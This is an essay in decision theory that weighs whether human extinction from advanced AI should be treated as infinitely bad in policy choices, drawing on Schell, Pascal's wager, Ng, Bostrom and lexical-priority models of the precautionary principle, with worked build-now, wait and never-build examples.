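# Should extinction risk be treated as infinitely bad when choosing AI policy?

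## The policy choice and the concepts needed to analyse it

Advanced artificial intelligence (AI) might cure diseases, speed up science and make most people far richer, but it might also kill everyone. Some people who write about AI policy hold that human extinction is infinitely bad, so no benefit could justify even a small chance of it. The American writer Jonathan Schell applied this idea to nuclear weapons in the 1980s. Whether it gives sound advice depends on what "infinitely bad" means. The phrase has at least three readings in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, and they can lead to different policies.

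### What governments and companies have to decide

The policy choice covers whether anyone should build AI much more capable than today's, when, under what conditions, and how much of the effort should go into safety. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in virtually every domain. The ban would last until there was broad scientific agreement that the work could proceed safely and strong public support for it. In the institute's polling, cited in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), 64% of Americans wanted no superintelligence until developers could show it to be safe and controllable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) sets out how such a ban might work between states, potentially for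 decades. It raises the question of how governments should respond to even a 10% chance of extinction. It also acknowledges that postponement would mean the world forgoing useful AI, the United States giving up its technological lead, and industry and financial markets bearing costs.

In 2026 much of the argument shifted to speed. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) used "pacing" to mean controlling when AIs above a set level of capability arrive. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that not building AI deprives people of its benefits or leaves it to authoritarian states, while building it too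 fast is reckless. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he rejected a pause as infeasible and undesirable. He proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, audits and outside evaluators inside the companies, and would limit how fast AI may improve itself.

The AI Futures Project, a research group that publishes scenarios of AI development, replied the next day. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) wanted a pause on AI research as soon as possible, followed by a serious attempt at an international deal. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, but Lifland thinks that would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China. They disagree mostly about facts, and neither argument depends on treating extinction as infinitely bad.

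The resources a company devotes to safety are easiest to measure in computing power, or compute. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes an example company that uses 64% of its compute to make models more capable and 4% for other research, a category that includes safety. Under the paper's proposal, those shares might become 19% and 11%. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, by the economist Li Gan (2026), models the same allocation over the months in which AI comes to surpass top human experts. At full speed, the company in Gan's model uses 5% of its compute for safety research, and the chance of catastrophe over the period is 75%, a figure taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project. If the company first puts all its compute into safety and then follows the original development path late, the chance falls to 8% in one version of the policy,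 and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. Gan does not convert the risk and the lost services into a common unit. Choosing a policy requires a judgement about how much lost service a given reduction in risk is worth, and the claim that extinction is infinitely bad is one proposed answer.

### Extinction and existential catastrophe

Extinction risk is the probability that humanity dies out, from AI or any other cause, over a stated period. The period matters because small risks accumulate. As Gan explains, a hazard of 0.01 a month adds up to 0.12 over a year, which gives a probability of 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11%.

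Existential catastrophe is a wider notion than extinction. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds that extinction leaves out much of what worries people who study these risks. A nuclear war could leave a small population at subsistence level that never rebuilds an advanced civilisation. A totalitarian regime could use new technology to take permanent control of the world. In both cases people survive, but most of the value of the future is lost. Greaves also qualifies the concept of extinction. Humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so the catastrophe is dying out early. And the end of *Homo sapiens* need not be a catastrophe if successors with comparable intelligence and sentience carry on. Mogensen (2023), in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, describes a future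 with no human bodies and billions of computer-run minds that descend from scans of people. Such cases are hard to classify as extinction or survival, though Mogensen points out that they matter less when considering the nearer future.

Some published figures cover outcomes other than extinction. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports a survey of 2,778 researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, in which between 37.8% and 51.4% gave at least a 10% chance to consequences "as serious as human extinction", a phrase that also covers other equally serious outcomes. Gan's 75% is for an irreversible loss of human control over AI, which people might survive.

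The difference between extinction and permanent tyranny also matters for policy, because a measure can lower the risk of one and raise the risk of the other. The paper proposing an international agreement concedes that the agreement would open some paths to authoritarian rule, though in its view fewer than the present course does. A government that put an infinite penalty on extinction and a finite one on permanent tyranny would accept any risk of tyranny to reduce the risk of extinction even slightly. That is hard to defend if the reason for the infinite penalty is the loss of humanity's future, since permanent tyranny would destroy most of the same future.

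Not everyone agrees that early extinction would be enormously bad. Greaves observes that this judgement follows easily if the value of a world is the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It is less clear on views that count only effects on particular people, or that give relieving suffering much higher priority than promoting happiness. A few writers think early extinction would be good on balance because of what humans do to animals.

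### Utility, expected utility and the axioms

In decision theory, utility is a number that measures how strongly someone prefers one outcome to another. Mogensen warns that many moral philosophers use the same word for happiness or welfare, and confusing the two meanings leads to problems later.

Utility can be measured by looking at preferences between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If she finds a certain trip to Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok's utility is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam's to Cardiff's. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok has 0.75. If they have 1 and 5, Bangkok has 4. Both scales describe the same preferences, because the zero point and the unit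 are arbitrary. A utility for extinction therefore has meaning only relative to the utilities of two other outcomes, and choosing one amounts to saying which gambles with extinction one would accept.

The expected utility of an option is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability:

EU = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences among gambles obey four axioms ranks those gambles as if by expected utility. One axiom, completeness, requires that a person can compare any two options. Another, transitivity, requires that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. A government would violate transitivity if it preferred waiting to building AI now, never building to waiting, and building now to never building. It would pay a little for each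 change of policy, and after three changes it would have its original policy and less money.

Independence is the axiom that a component common to two gambles should not affect how they rank. If an asteroid has a 1% chance of ending humanity whichever of two AI policies a government picks, that risk gives no reason to prefer either policy. Many people violate independence in well-known test cases. Risk-weighted rules don't assume independence, and they give worse outcomes more weight than their probabilities alone would.

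Most of the dispute over infinite badness concerns the continuity axiom, which holds that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The axiom implies that a small enough chance of any outcome, however terrible, can be worth taking for a modest gain. Many people balk at this and say they would not accept any probability of death in return for $10. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the same people would cross a road to pick up a $10 bill they had dropped, even though crossing carries a tiny chance of death.

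Stefánsson points out in *Continuity and Catastrophic Risk* that the road-crossing reply shows that people take such gambles, not that refusing them would be irrational. He gives a more fundamental argument for continuity, which does not rely on independence. It considers a social planner who ranks outcomes from best to worst in small steps. She accepts that the second-best outcome is exactly as good as some gamble between the best and the third-best. She also accepts that if the bad result of a gamble becomes slightly worse, a somewhat higher chance of the good result can make up for it. Repeating this trade-off eventually makes the bad result the worst outcome on the list, while the chance of the good result stays below certainty. By transitivity, the planner then finds the second-best outcome exactly as good as a gamble that risks catastrophe for a tiny improvement.

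A planner who still refuses can deny the trade-off at the point where the bad result becomes catastrophic, and Stefánsson shows that this position is consistent. The drawback is that it requires a sharp break in value somewhere on the list. Extinction is a more natural place for a break than most, since humanity either survives or does not. But the outcomes just above it, such as a few hundred survivors with poor prospects, look only slightly better, so it is strange to treat that last step as different in kind from all the others.

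### Three meanings of "infinitely bad"

**Infinite disvalue** gives extinction a utility of minus infinity. **Lexical priority** ranks options first by how well they avoid extinction and uses other goods only to break ties, as a dictionary orders words by their first letter and then by their second. It doesn't assign extinction a number. With **unbounded utility**, extinction has a finite utility on a scale where outcomes can be better or worse without limit. People who loosely call extinction an infinite loss may mean only this last claim, that it is a huge but finite number of times worse than any ordinary harm.

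A small calculation separates the three. Let A be survival with all the benefits of advanced AI, worth 110. Let B be survival with somewhat fewer benefits, worth 105, and let C be extinction, with utility e. Continuity requires a probability of extinction, x, at which the gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B:

110(1 − x) + e·x = 105, so x = 5 / (110 − e)

If e is 0, x is about 4.5%, and if e is −1,000,000, x is about one in 200,000. x shrinks as e falls but stays above zero for any finite e, so unbounded utility is compatible with continuity.

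If extinction has a value of minus infinity, no such x exists. Any positive chance of extinction gives the gamble an expected value of minus infinity, which ranks it below B. If the chance is exactly zero, the gamble is simply A, which ranks above B. Alan Hájek describes the opposite case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Pascal’s Wager*, in which someone who gives salvation infinite utility prefers every gamble on it, however small the chance of winning it, to a sure dollar.

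Lexical priority produces the same jump, since B carries no risk of extinction and the gamble always carries some. The philosopher Nick Bostrom once proposed a rule of this kind, "maxipok", which tells decision-makers to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. Stefánsson notes that maxipok breaches continuity because of this jump. Unlike infinite disvalue, lexical priority can distinguish between different risks of extinction. It ranks an option with a 4% risk above one with a 6% risk, whereas multiplying either probability by minus infinity gives minus infinity.

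If utility is unbounded, an agent may prefer a gamble with infinitely many possible outcomes to every one of those outcomes. This problem does not arise when the number of outcomes is finite. Mogensen explains that the natural extensions of the axioms rule it out by requiring utility to have both a ceiling and a floor. A utility scale without a floor also leaves open how bad extinction is, so someone has to argue for a number.

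### Three policies compared

Suppose a government can build advanced AI now, wait some years while safety research continues, or never build it. In this illustration, survival is worth 100 without advanced AI, 110 if AI's benefits arrive soon, and 105 if they arrive after a delay in which some people die whom earlier AI could have saved.

| Policy | Extinction risk | Utility if humanity survives | Expected utility, extinction at 0 | Expected utility, extinction at −130 | Expected utility, extinction at −1,000 |
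|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 6% | 110 | 103.4 | 95.6 | 43.4 |
| Wait | 4% | 105 | 100.8 | 95.6 | 60.8 |
| Never build | 5% | 100 | 95.0 | 88.5 | 45.0 |

The 5% assigned to never building follows Bostrom's argument in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) that it is risky to launch superintelligence now, later or never. Without superintelligence, about 170,000 people would continue to die every day, and humanity would still face other existential risks that seem likely to grow as technology advances. Bostrom therefore compares the choice to a heart patient's decision about dangerous surgery rather than to Russian roulette. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, an Effective Altruism Forum post, also found that going ahead could be a rational gamble for humanity when the risk is a few percent.

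With extinction at 0, building now comes out best. Its extra benefits outweigh its extra two percentage points of risk. Now let extinction have some other utility, e. Building now and waiting are equally good when

0.94 × 110 + 0.06e = 0.96 × 105 + 0.04e

The left side is 103.4 + 0.06e and the right side is 100.8 + 0.04e, so 0.02e = −2.6 and e = −130. Waiting is better if extinction scores below −130, so extinction need not be infinitely bad for waiting to be better. At −130, the fall from survival without AI to extinction is 230 points, which is 23 times the 10-point gain from having advanced AI soon. If extinction scores 0, the fall is 10 times the gain. These ratios are the same for any choice of zero point and unit. Many people would put the loss of everyone alive, and of all later generations, at far more than 23 times the benefit of a very successful technology, and for them ordinary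 expected utility already favours waiting in this example.

The same arithmetic applies to safety spending. Suppose extra spending would cut the risk of building now from 6% to 5% but slightly reduce the value of survival, because the money or compute has other uses. If extinction is valued at 0, the spending is worthwhile as long as it reduces the value of survival by less than about 1.2 points. The limit rises to about 2.5 points if extinction is valued at −130, and to about 11.7 points at −1,000, which is more than the whole benefit of having AI soon.

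If the penalty for extinction is finite, the best policy depends on the facts. Someone who sees little danger outside AI might think that never building carries a 1% risk, in which case it would become the best policy once extinction scored below −88. If instead waiting reduced the risk only from 6% to 5.9%, extinction would have to score below about −4,600 before waiting beat building now. How much a delay reduces risk depends on how productive safety research is, and Gan observes that nobody has measured this productivity in units of hazard.

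## Infinite disvalue and the paralysis objection

Giving extinction a utility of minus infinity is meant to rule out gambles with human survival, since no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of an infinite loss. Jonathan Schell made the best-known argument of this kind, about nuclear war. But if every available policy carries some risk of extinction, all the policies have the same expected utility, so expected utility can't be used to choose between them.

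### Schell's argument

Schell (1982), in *The Fate of the Earth*, wrote when the world had some fifty thousand nuclear warheads. He went through the damage that a full-scale war might do to the ozone layer, the climate, crops and ocean life, and concluded that it could kill everyone. He did not think this was certain. War might never come, the two sides might hold back some of their weapons, the global effects might be moderate, and the natural world might withstand them. His argument concerns how to act despite that uncertainty, and it has roughly five steps:

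1. A nuclear war might cause human extinction.
2. Other risks threaten particular purposes and leave people alive to pursue new ones, but extinction would end all human purposes for ever.
3. Nobody would get a second chance.
4. The stake is therefore infinite, and since "a fraction of infinity is still infinity", a low probability does not make it smaller.
5. People therefore have no right to gamble with extinction, and should treat the possibility as if it were a certainty.

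Steps 2 and 3 show that extinction is unlike any other loss, but they do not show that it is infinitely bad. Someone who loses a whole fortune still loses a finite amount. One person's death also ends all their plans and allows no second chance, yet people accept small risks of death every day. Schell could reply that other people carry on after one person dies, whereas nobody carries on after extinction. That makes extinction far worse than a single death, but not infinitely worse. He may not have meant "infinite" literally, since he offered it as an analogy and called the stake infinite "humanly speaking".

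Step 5 causes a different problem. If a 1% chance of extinction is morally the same as certain extinction, a treaty that cut the chance from 100% to 1% would achieve nothing. Yet Schell wanted governments to withdraw the threat without delay, which makes sense only if lower probabilities are better.

Schell's next chapter makes this problem worse. He imagines a council with the power to do whatever is necessary to prevent nuclear extinction. It destroys the weapons, then the factories that make them, then the factories that make those factories, and finally the blueprints. But people who know the physics could still rebuild everything within a few decades. So by his account no policy reduces the risk to zero, and if extinction has a utility of minus infinity, the council's most drastic measures have the same expected utility as doing nothing.

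### Pascal's wager

Schell's fourth step has the same form as Pascal's wager. The French mathematician Blaise Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that it is rational to live as a believer even if God probably does not exist, because a believer stands to gain an infinite reward. Let p be the probability that God exists, and let f be the finite value of a believer's life if he does not. Then

EU(belief) = p × ∞ + (1 − p) × f = ∞

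If an unbeliever's expected utility is finite, belief is the better choice for any probability above zero that God exists. Schell's argument makes the infinite value negative. Any policy with a positive chance of extinction then has an expected utility of minus infinity, so a policy with no such chance would always be better.

Schell has better evidence for his probability than Pascal had, because he draws on physics and the size of the arsenals. But his argument still needs a policy with no chance of the infinite loss to compare the others with, just as Pascal's needs a way of life with no chance of the infinite reward.

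Alan Hájek challenged Pascal's contrast between belief and unbelief in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* (2003). Suppose someone tosses a coin and decides to believe only if it lands heads. Half of infinity is infinity, so this plan has the same expected utility as believing straight away, as does a plan to believe only after winning a lottery. Whatever people do today, they might eventually come to believe, so every action has infinite expected utility and the wager gives no reason to prefer belief.

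A person can also decline the wager simply because they lack an infinitely strong preference for heaven, as Bostrom (2011) points out in *Infinite Ethics*. Colyvan, Justus and Regan (2010), in *The natural environment is valuable but not infinitely valuable*, doubt that anyone has infinitely strong preferences. People who did would give up any amount of money for a minuscule chance of getting what they wanted, and would be just as happy with a small chance as with a large one. Nobody behaves like this, even when human lives are at stake. This doesn't refute Schell, who was describing how people ought to choose, but it means he needs a reason to treat extinction as infinitely bad.

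### Could humanity's future be worth an infinite amount?

One possible reason to treat extinction as infinitely bad is that the future might contain an infinite amount of welfare, and extinction would destroy all of it. In *Should we be very cautious or extremely cautious…*, the economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1991) argued that people should be extremely cautious if humanity's expected welfare is infinite, and otherwise only very cautious. By extreme caution he meant refusing to do anything that might lower humanity's chance of survival, however large the finite benefit.

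Suppose expected welfare is infinite and a generation gives later generations' welfare only a thousandth of the weight it gives its own. A thousandth of infinity is still infinity, so when survival is at risk, that generation has to choose as if it cared about everyone equally. Ng considered letting the present generation trade its own welfare directly against the probability of extinction, for example by accepting a 0.1% risk in return for a fixed gain. He found this inconsistent with the finite rate at which the same generation would trade its own welfare for future welfare when no risk was involved. Both it and later generations could be better off if it required a larger gain before accepting the risk and gave up less of its own welfare in the riskless trades.

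Ng then calculated whether expected welfare is in fact infinite. He multiplied total welfare at each future moment by the probability that humanity survives until then, and added up the results. If total welfare starts at W and grows at a rate i, while the probability of survival falls at a rate r, the sum is

W / (r − i) if r is greater than i, and infinite otherwise

Ng guessed that r is about 0.01% a year. The sum would be infinite if the world's population kept growing faster than that, and it was growing by more than 1% a year, but such growth can't last. After 20,000 years of 1% growth, the population would be more than 10⁸⁶ times its present size, and human bodies would need more matter than exists within 20,000 light years. Even if people travelled at the speed of light, the matter they could reach would grow only roughly as the cube of time. If welfare can grow no faster than kt³,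 where t is time and k is a constant, the sum is at most 6k/r⁴, which may be enormous but is finite for any constant r above zero. Ng allowed that genetic engineering might make each person a trillion times happier, but he thought that brains able to feel so much would eventually have to be bigger, so the same limit on matter would apply.

Ng concluded that people should be very cautious, but not necessarily extremely so. In a later commentary, *Justifying the precautionary principle with expected net-welfare maximization* (2017), he argued that the degree of precaution should vary, with more precaution where the benefits are high compared with the costs.

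The 1991 argument has a gap because it assumes that the yearly risk of extinction never falls towards zero. If there is even a one-in-a-billion chance that humanity will last for ever at a steady level of welfare, expected welfare is infinite again. Ng appealed to the second law of thermodynamics, which implies that a closed universe will eventually run down, but he admitted that nobody knows whether the universe is closed.

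An infinite universe would not support Schell's conclusion either. Bostrom argues that, on current evidence, the universe probably contains infinitely many happy people and infinitely many unhappy ones. Adding or subtracting a finite amount of happiness or unhappiness leaves both infinite totals unchanged, so if we judge acts by the total welfare in the world, causing a genocide is no worse than preventing one. He calls this infinitarian paralysis. It applies to human extinction too, if humanity's future contains only a finite amount of welfare.

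Tarsney and Wilkinson, in *Longtermism in an Infinite World*, think a theory that avoids this result has reasonable prospects. When people can affect only a finite part of the universe, many such theories let them ignore the rest. That restores ordinary comparisons but makes the value at stake finite. Tarsney and Wilkinson add that our actions would have infinite predictable effects in some improbable physical scenarios, and that these remain an unsolved problem. An argument from total welfare that extinction is infinitely bad has to rely on scenarios like these.

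### Minus infinity in the three-policy example

Suppose that someone gives extinction infinite disvalue anyway. In the three-policy example, the expected utilities become

Build now: 0.94 × 110 + 0.06 × (−∞) = −∞

Wait: 0.96 × 105 + 0.04 × (−∞) = −∞

Never build: 0.95 × 100 + 0.05 × (−∞) = −∞

The three policies tie, so a 4% risk ranks equal with a 6% risk. A safety measure that cuts the risk from 6% to 5% has no value, even if it costs nothing. DesRoches (2020), in *On the Concept and Conservation of Critical Natural Capital*, gives a more extreme case about the ozone layer. Doing nothing leaves a 95% chance of losing it and intervening leaves a 1% chance, but the two options have the same expected utility if the loss has a utility of minus infinity.

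Bartha and DesRoches (2017), in *The Relatively Infinite Value of the Environment*, call this the problem of swamping, because the infinite value swamps the probabilities. They also describe a problem of discrimination. If saving any area of habitat has infinite value, saving a large area is no better than saving a small one. The same problem applies to extinction because, although humanity either dies out or doesn't, it can die out at different times. If extinction is infinitely bad whenever it happens, dying out in a million years is as bad as dying out this century. Since humanity will die out eventually, a policy that postponed extinction by a million years would then have no value. Someone could avoid this by assigning minus infinity only to extinction before a certain date, but would then need to explain why extinction a day before that date is infinitely worse than extinction a day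 after it.

The tie also extends to decisions unrelated to AI. An asteroid might end humanity whatever a health ministry does, so each of the ministry's options has an expected utility of minus infinity, and a good vaccination programme ranks equal with a bad one. This violates the independence axiom, because the shared risk erases every difference between the options. The result is the same as in Hájek's objection to Pascal, with an infinite loss in place of an infinite reward.

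A defender might reply that most acts carry zero probability of extinction, so only a few unusually dangerous ones have an expected value of minus infinity. But a probability of zero would require extinction to be impossible, not just very unlikely. No government can be that confident about the century ahead, whatever it decides about AI.

### Prohibiting the gamble

Someone can forbid gambles with extinction without assigning extinction a numerical value. In *The Imperative of Responsibility*, the philosopher Hans Jonas set the rule that no one may ever stake "the existence or essence of man as a whole". Because the rule includes humanity's essence, it also covers some catastrophes that people would survive. According to the Claremont Review of Books' *Technology Philosophy and Faith*, Jonas thought that people needed new principles because their power to change the world was growing exponentially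 while their ability to foresee the results was shrinking.

Without a number there is nothing to multiply by infinity, so the rule doesn't produce a tie. What it forbids depends on what counts as staking humanity's existence. If any choice that leaves a chance of extinction counts, the rule forbids all three policies and can't help a government that has to choose one of them. If only acts that create a new danger count, it forbids building AI now or after a delay, and permits never building it. In the example, never building AI carries a 5% risk and building it after a delay carries 4%, so the rule would forbid the policy that gives humanity the best chance of surviving. A defender could accept this by arguing that people are more responsible for dangers they create than for dangers they fail to prevent. That is a respectable moral view, but someone could hold it without thinking that extinction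 is infinitely bad.

This conflict is sharper for AI than for nuclear weapons. Nuclear disarmament might bring other dangers, but few people expect nuclear weapons to prevent extinction from other causes. Advanced AI might cause extinction, but it might also help prevent it, for instance by speeding up vaccine development against an engineered pandemic. Forgoing AI would leave such risks in place. A ban would also face the difficulty Schell described, because people would still know how to build AI after a government had destroyed the chips and closed the factories.

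Supporters and opponents of building AI can both appeal to infinite disvalue. Opponents can point to the chance that AI kills everyone, and supporters can point to the chance that humanity dies from something AI would have stopped. Pascal's wager faces a similar objection, since a different god might punish the people who accept it. If supporters add that AI might bring an infinite benefit, the expected utility of building it includes both plus infinity and minus infinity, whose sum is undefined.

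### Comparing the probabilities directly

The natural response is that a 4% chance of extinction is obviously better than a 6% chance, and that a sensible rule should compare the two probabilities before multiplying by infinity. George Schlesinger proposed a rule like this for Pascal's wager, under which people should choose the action most likely to secure the reward when every action has infinite expected value.

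Bostrom extends the idea to infinite losses. Under his extended decision rule, a person takes each act's probability of leading to an infinitely good world, subtracts its probability of leading to an infinitely bad one, and keeps the acts with the highest result. If several acts tie, the person chooses among them by their expected value, assuming the world is finite. If extinction is the only infinite outcome, the three policies score −0.06, −0.04 and −0.05 at the first step, so the rule selects waiting.

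A different repair changes the arithmetic. The hyperreal numbers include infinitely large numbers that follow the ordinary rules of multiplication and subtraction. If ω is one of them and extinction has a utility of −ω, then

EU(build now) − EU(wait) = (103.4 − 0.06ω) − (100.8 − 0.04ω) = 2.6 − 0.02ω

This is negative, so waiting is better, whichever infinite ω we use. When extinction had a finite utility, building now was better if that utility was above −130.

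In a third approach, Bartha and DesRoches drop the continuity axiom and keep the other standard ones. They replace the single utility of each outcome with a relative utility, U(A, B; Z), which measures how good A is compared with B, starting from a worse outcome Z. If continuity holds, U(A, B; Z) is the probability p at which a person finds getting A for certain exactly as good as a gamble that gives B with probability p and Z otherwise. For the traveller in the first section, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 relative to Cardiff, starting from Amsterdam.

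Suppose someone prefers survival worth 110 to survival worth 105 but would not accept any chance of extinction to get the better outcome. Measured from extinction, the relative utility of the two outcomes is 1, because the difference between them is negligible compared with the distance from either to extinction. Measured from survival without AI, worth 100, the relative utility of 105 to 110 is 0.5, and the person finds 105 as good as an even chance of 110 or 100. Bartha and DesRoches can therefore treat extinction as infinitely worse than survival and still measure the differences between ways of surviving, which solves the problem of discrimination. They can distinguish an early extinction from a late one in the same way.

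Their method also solves the problem of swamping. Starting from extinction, the utility of a policy relative to certain survival is simply its probability of survival. The three repairs give the following results:

| Policy | Minus infinity | First step of Bostrom's rule | Hyperreal expected utility | Relative utility, starting from extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −∞ | −0.06 | 103.4 − 0.06ω | 0.94 |
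| Wait | −∞ | −0.04 | 100.8 − 0.04ω | 0.96 |
| Never build | −∞ | −0.05 | 95 − 0.05ω | 0.95 |

All three rank waiting first, never building second and building now last. They also agree when two policies carry the same risk. If better safety methods cut the risk of building now to 4%, the same as for waiting, all three rank building now above waiting. Bostrom's rule then depends on the finite values, and survival is worth 110 with early AI but 105 with late AI. In the hyperreal sums, the ω terms cancel, leaving building now 4.8 points ahead. With relative utilities, DesRoches changes the starting point to a gamble with the same risk but a less valuable form of survival. If that survival is worth 100, waiting has a utility of 0.5 relative to building now.

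Each repair therefore ranks policies first by their probability of extinction and uses other goods only to break ties, a rule called lexical priority. Colyvan and colleagues argued the converse, that ranking one good lexically above another gives it infinite value in units of the lower good.

The repairs also conflict with part of Schell's argument. A fraction of ω is still infinite, as he claimed, but 0.04ω is smaller than 0.06ω, so possible extinction is no longer as bad as certain extinction. A government that accepts any of these repairs can prefer lower risks to higher ones and no longer needs an option with no risk.

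Bartha and DesRoches offer relative utility as a rigorous way to represent the priority of avoiding extinction, though they do not claim that their model gets every detail right. The method does not show that extinction deserves this priority, since it can also represent someone who would accept a small risk of extinction for a large enough benefit.

The repaired rules give avoiding extinction very strong priority. If survival after a delay were worth 1 instead of 105, they would still choose waiting, because its 4% risk of extinction is lower than the alternatives' 5% and 6%. Other goods would matter only when the probabilities of extinction were exactly equal, which would almost never happen. Bostrom makes this point against people who hope that remote infinite possibilities will cancel out. The probabilities depend on analogies, hunches and the opinions of various authorities, and it would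 be close to miraculous if they balanced to the nineteenth decimal place. Under minus infinity, the vaccination programme ranked equal with every alternative. Under the repaired rules, it would rank above or below them because of a minute difference in its estimated effect on human survival.

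## Lexical priority for avoiding extinction

Lexical priority can give each option one number for survival and another for everything else, and compare the second only when options tie on the first. This doesn't require infinite numbers. But even a very small difference in extinction risk then overrides everything else, and attempts to soften this create other problems.

### The rule and what it costs

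Bartha and DesRoches published a simple version of the rule in 2021, and Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, restates it before criticising it. The version has two utility functions. One of them, u₁, is −1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it doesn't. The other, u₂, is an ordinary utility function covering all other costs and benefits. Each option has an expected utility on both functions, written EU₁ and EU₂, and if the catastrophe is extinction, EU₁ is just the probability of extinction with a minus sign in front. Option B is better than option A if

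EU₁(B) > EU₁(A), or EU₁(B) = EU₁(A) and EU₂(B) > EU₂(A)

The table applies this to the three-policy example, with u₂ set to 0 for extinction. In the last column, the value of survival with early AI is a million instead of 110.

| Policy | EU₁ (survival) | EU₂ if survival with early AI is worth 110 | EU₂ if it is worth 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | −0.06 | 103.4 | 940,000 |
| Wait | −0.04 | 100.8 | 100.8 |
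| Never build | −0.05 | 95 | 95 |

The rule selects waiting in both cases because −0.04 is the highest number in the survival column. It would still select waiting if the benefits of building now were a billion times larger.

Preferring a 4% risk to a 6% risk is easy to defend. But if engineers cut the risk of building now to 4.0001%, one in a million more than the risk of waiting, the rule would still select waiting, even if millions of people died because of the delay. Someone who maximised expected utility would agree only if they scored extinction below about −4.8 million, which makes the loss of humanity about 480,000 times as large as the gain from having AI soon. Some people would accept that ratio. If the difference in risk were one in a trillion, the ratio would have to be 480 billion, and lexical priority would still favour waiting. Nobody can estimate the risks of AI to six decimal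 places, let alone twelve, so when two policies have similar risks, the choice would depend on errors in the estimates.

Stefánsson uses a real case to show what lexical priority could make us give up. Before the physics laboratory CERN first ran its Large Hadron Collider in 2008, a few critics warned that it might create a black hole and end humanity. Some of them went to court, including the European Court of Human Rights, and lost. CERN's safety review found no danger, because nature had already produced such collisions many times. Stefánsson thinks CERN and the courts were right but could not have been 100% certain. The critics' arguments should have raised CERN's and the courts' estimates of the risk by some tiny amount. If cancelling the experiment carried no risk, lexical priority would then have required CERN to cancel it, however much it could have advanced physics.

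If cancelling also carried some risk, because physics could one day help humanity survive, the decision would depend on which of two tiny, largely speculative probabilities was smaller.

### A model of precaution

Bartha and DesRoches wanted to make sense of the precautionary principle, which appears in many environmental laws and treaties. Under the version in the Rio Declaration, a United Nations statement on the environment, scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures when there is a threat of serious or irreversible damage. This version doesn't specify how a government should choose between two measures or how much it should spend.

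Building on work by Martin Peterson, Stefánsson (2019), in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle*, proved that the principle, as a decision rule, is hard to combine with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. If better odds among the ordinary outcomes can make up for some increase in the chance of catastrophe, a precautionary rule either violates transitivity or gives conflicting advice about single decisions and sets of decisions. For example, it might approve each of a hundred chemicals but forbid the hundred together, even if the chemicals do not interact. *Deep Uncertainty and Incommensurability* extends Peterson's results to cases where the probabilities are unknown or the outcomes cannot be compared.

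Bartha and DesRoches avoid these results with a model in which no improvement in ordinary outcomes can make up for a higher chance of catastrophe. Like their relative utilities of 2017, the model violates only continuity among the standard axioms, but it needs just two ordinary utility functions and a threshold that separates catastrophes from other outcomes.

In the passages that Stefánsson quotes, they defend the lexical model on practical grounds, and they don't claim that catastrophes really are infinitely worse than other harms. Governments often have to act before anyone knows the probabilities and utilities well enough for an ordinary calculation, and a lexical model may then be a good enough approximation. It needs less information, because a government only has to know which policy is less likely to end in catastrophe, not how much less likely or what the policy would sacrifice.

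For some AI policies this is an advantage. If two plans differ only in how thoroughly a company tests its system, almost everyone would agree which is safer. But the disagreement over whether to build AI at all is partly about which policy carries the lower risk. Someone who puts the risk of never building at 1% instead of 5%, for instance, would rank that policy first. A government that doesn't know which estimate is right can't apply the rule. And because the size of the gap doesn't affect the ranking, the government can't use the rule to give large, well-established differences more weight than small, doubtful ones.

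In 2023, Daniel Steel and Paul Bartha extended the model to several catastrophes. If the catastrophes are equally bad and more than one can happen, a government should minimise the expected number of them. If a catastrophe is "terminal", meaning that nothing afterwards makes any difference, the government should minimise the probability that one occurs.

Minimizing the expected number of catastrophes can require a different budget from minimizing the chance of at least one. Suppose a government faces two independent threats. If it divides its safety budget evenly, each threat has a 10% chance of happening. If it concentrates on one, that threat's chance falls to 1% and the other's rises to 18.5%. Concentrating lowers the expected number of catastrophes from 0.2 to 0.195, so the government should concentrate if the threats are two regional famines. But concentrating also raises the chance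 that at least one happens from 19% to about 19.3%, so the government should divide the money evenly if either threat would end humanity.

The extension also helps with the conflict between extinction and permanent tyranny. Suppose an international agreement on AI would cut the risk of extinction from 6% to 4% but raise the risk of permanent tyranny from 1% to 4%. A government that gave absolute priority only to avoiding extinction would sign. If it counted both as terminal catastrophes, it would refuse, because the total risk would rise from 7% to 8%. But the two then count as exactly equally bad, and anything else added to the list needs its own justification. Boyer-Kassem and Duchêne (2023) generalise the model to include ethical catastrophes, prompted by rules that barred men who have sex with men from giving blood. Precaution against HIV had seemed to justify discrimination, which some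 people would also refuse to trade off against anything else.

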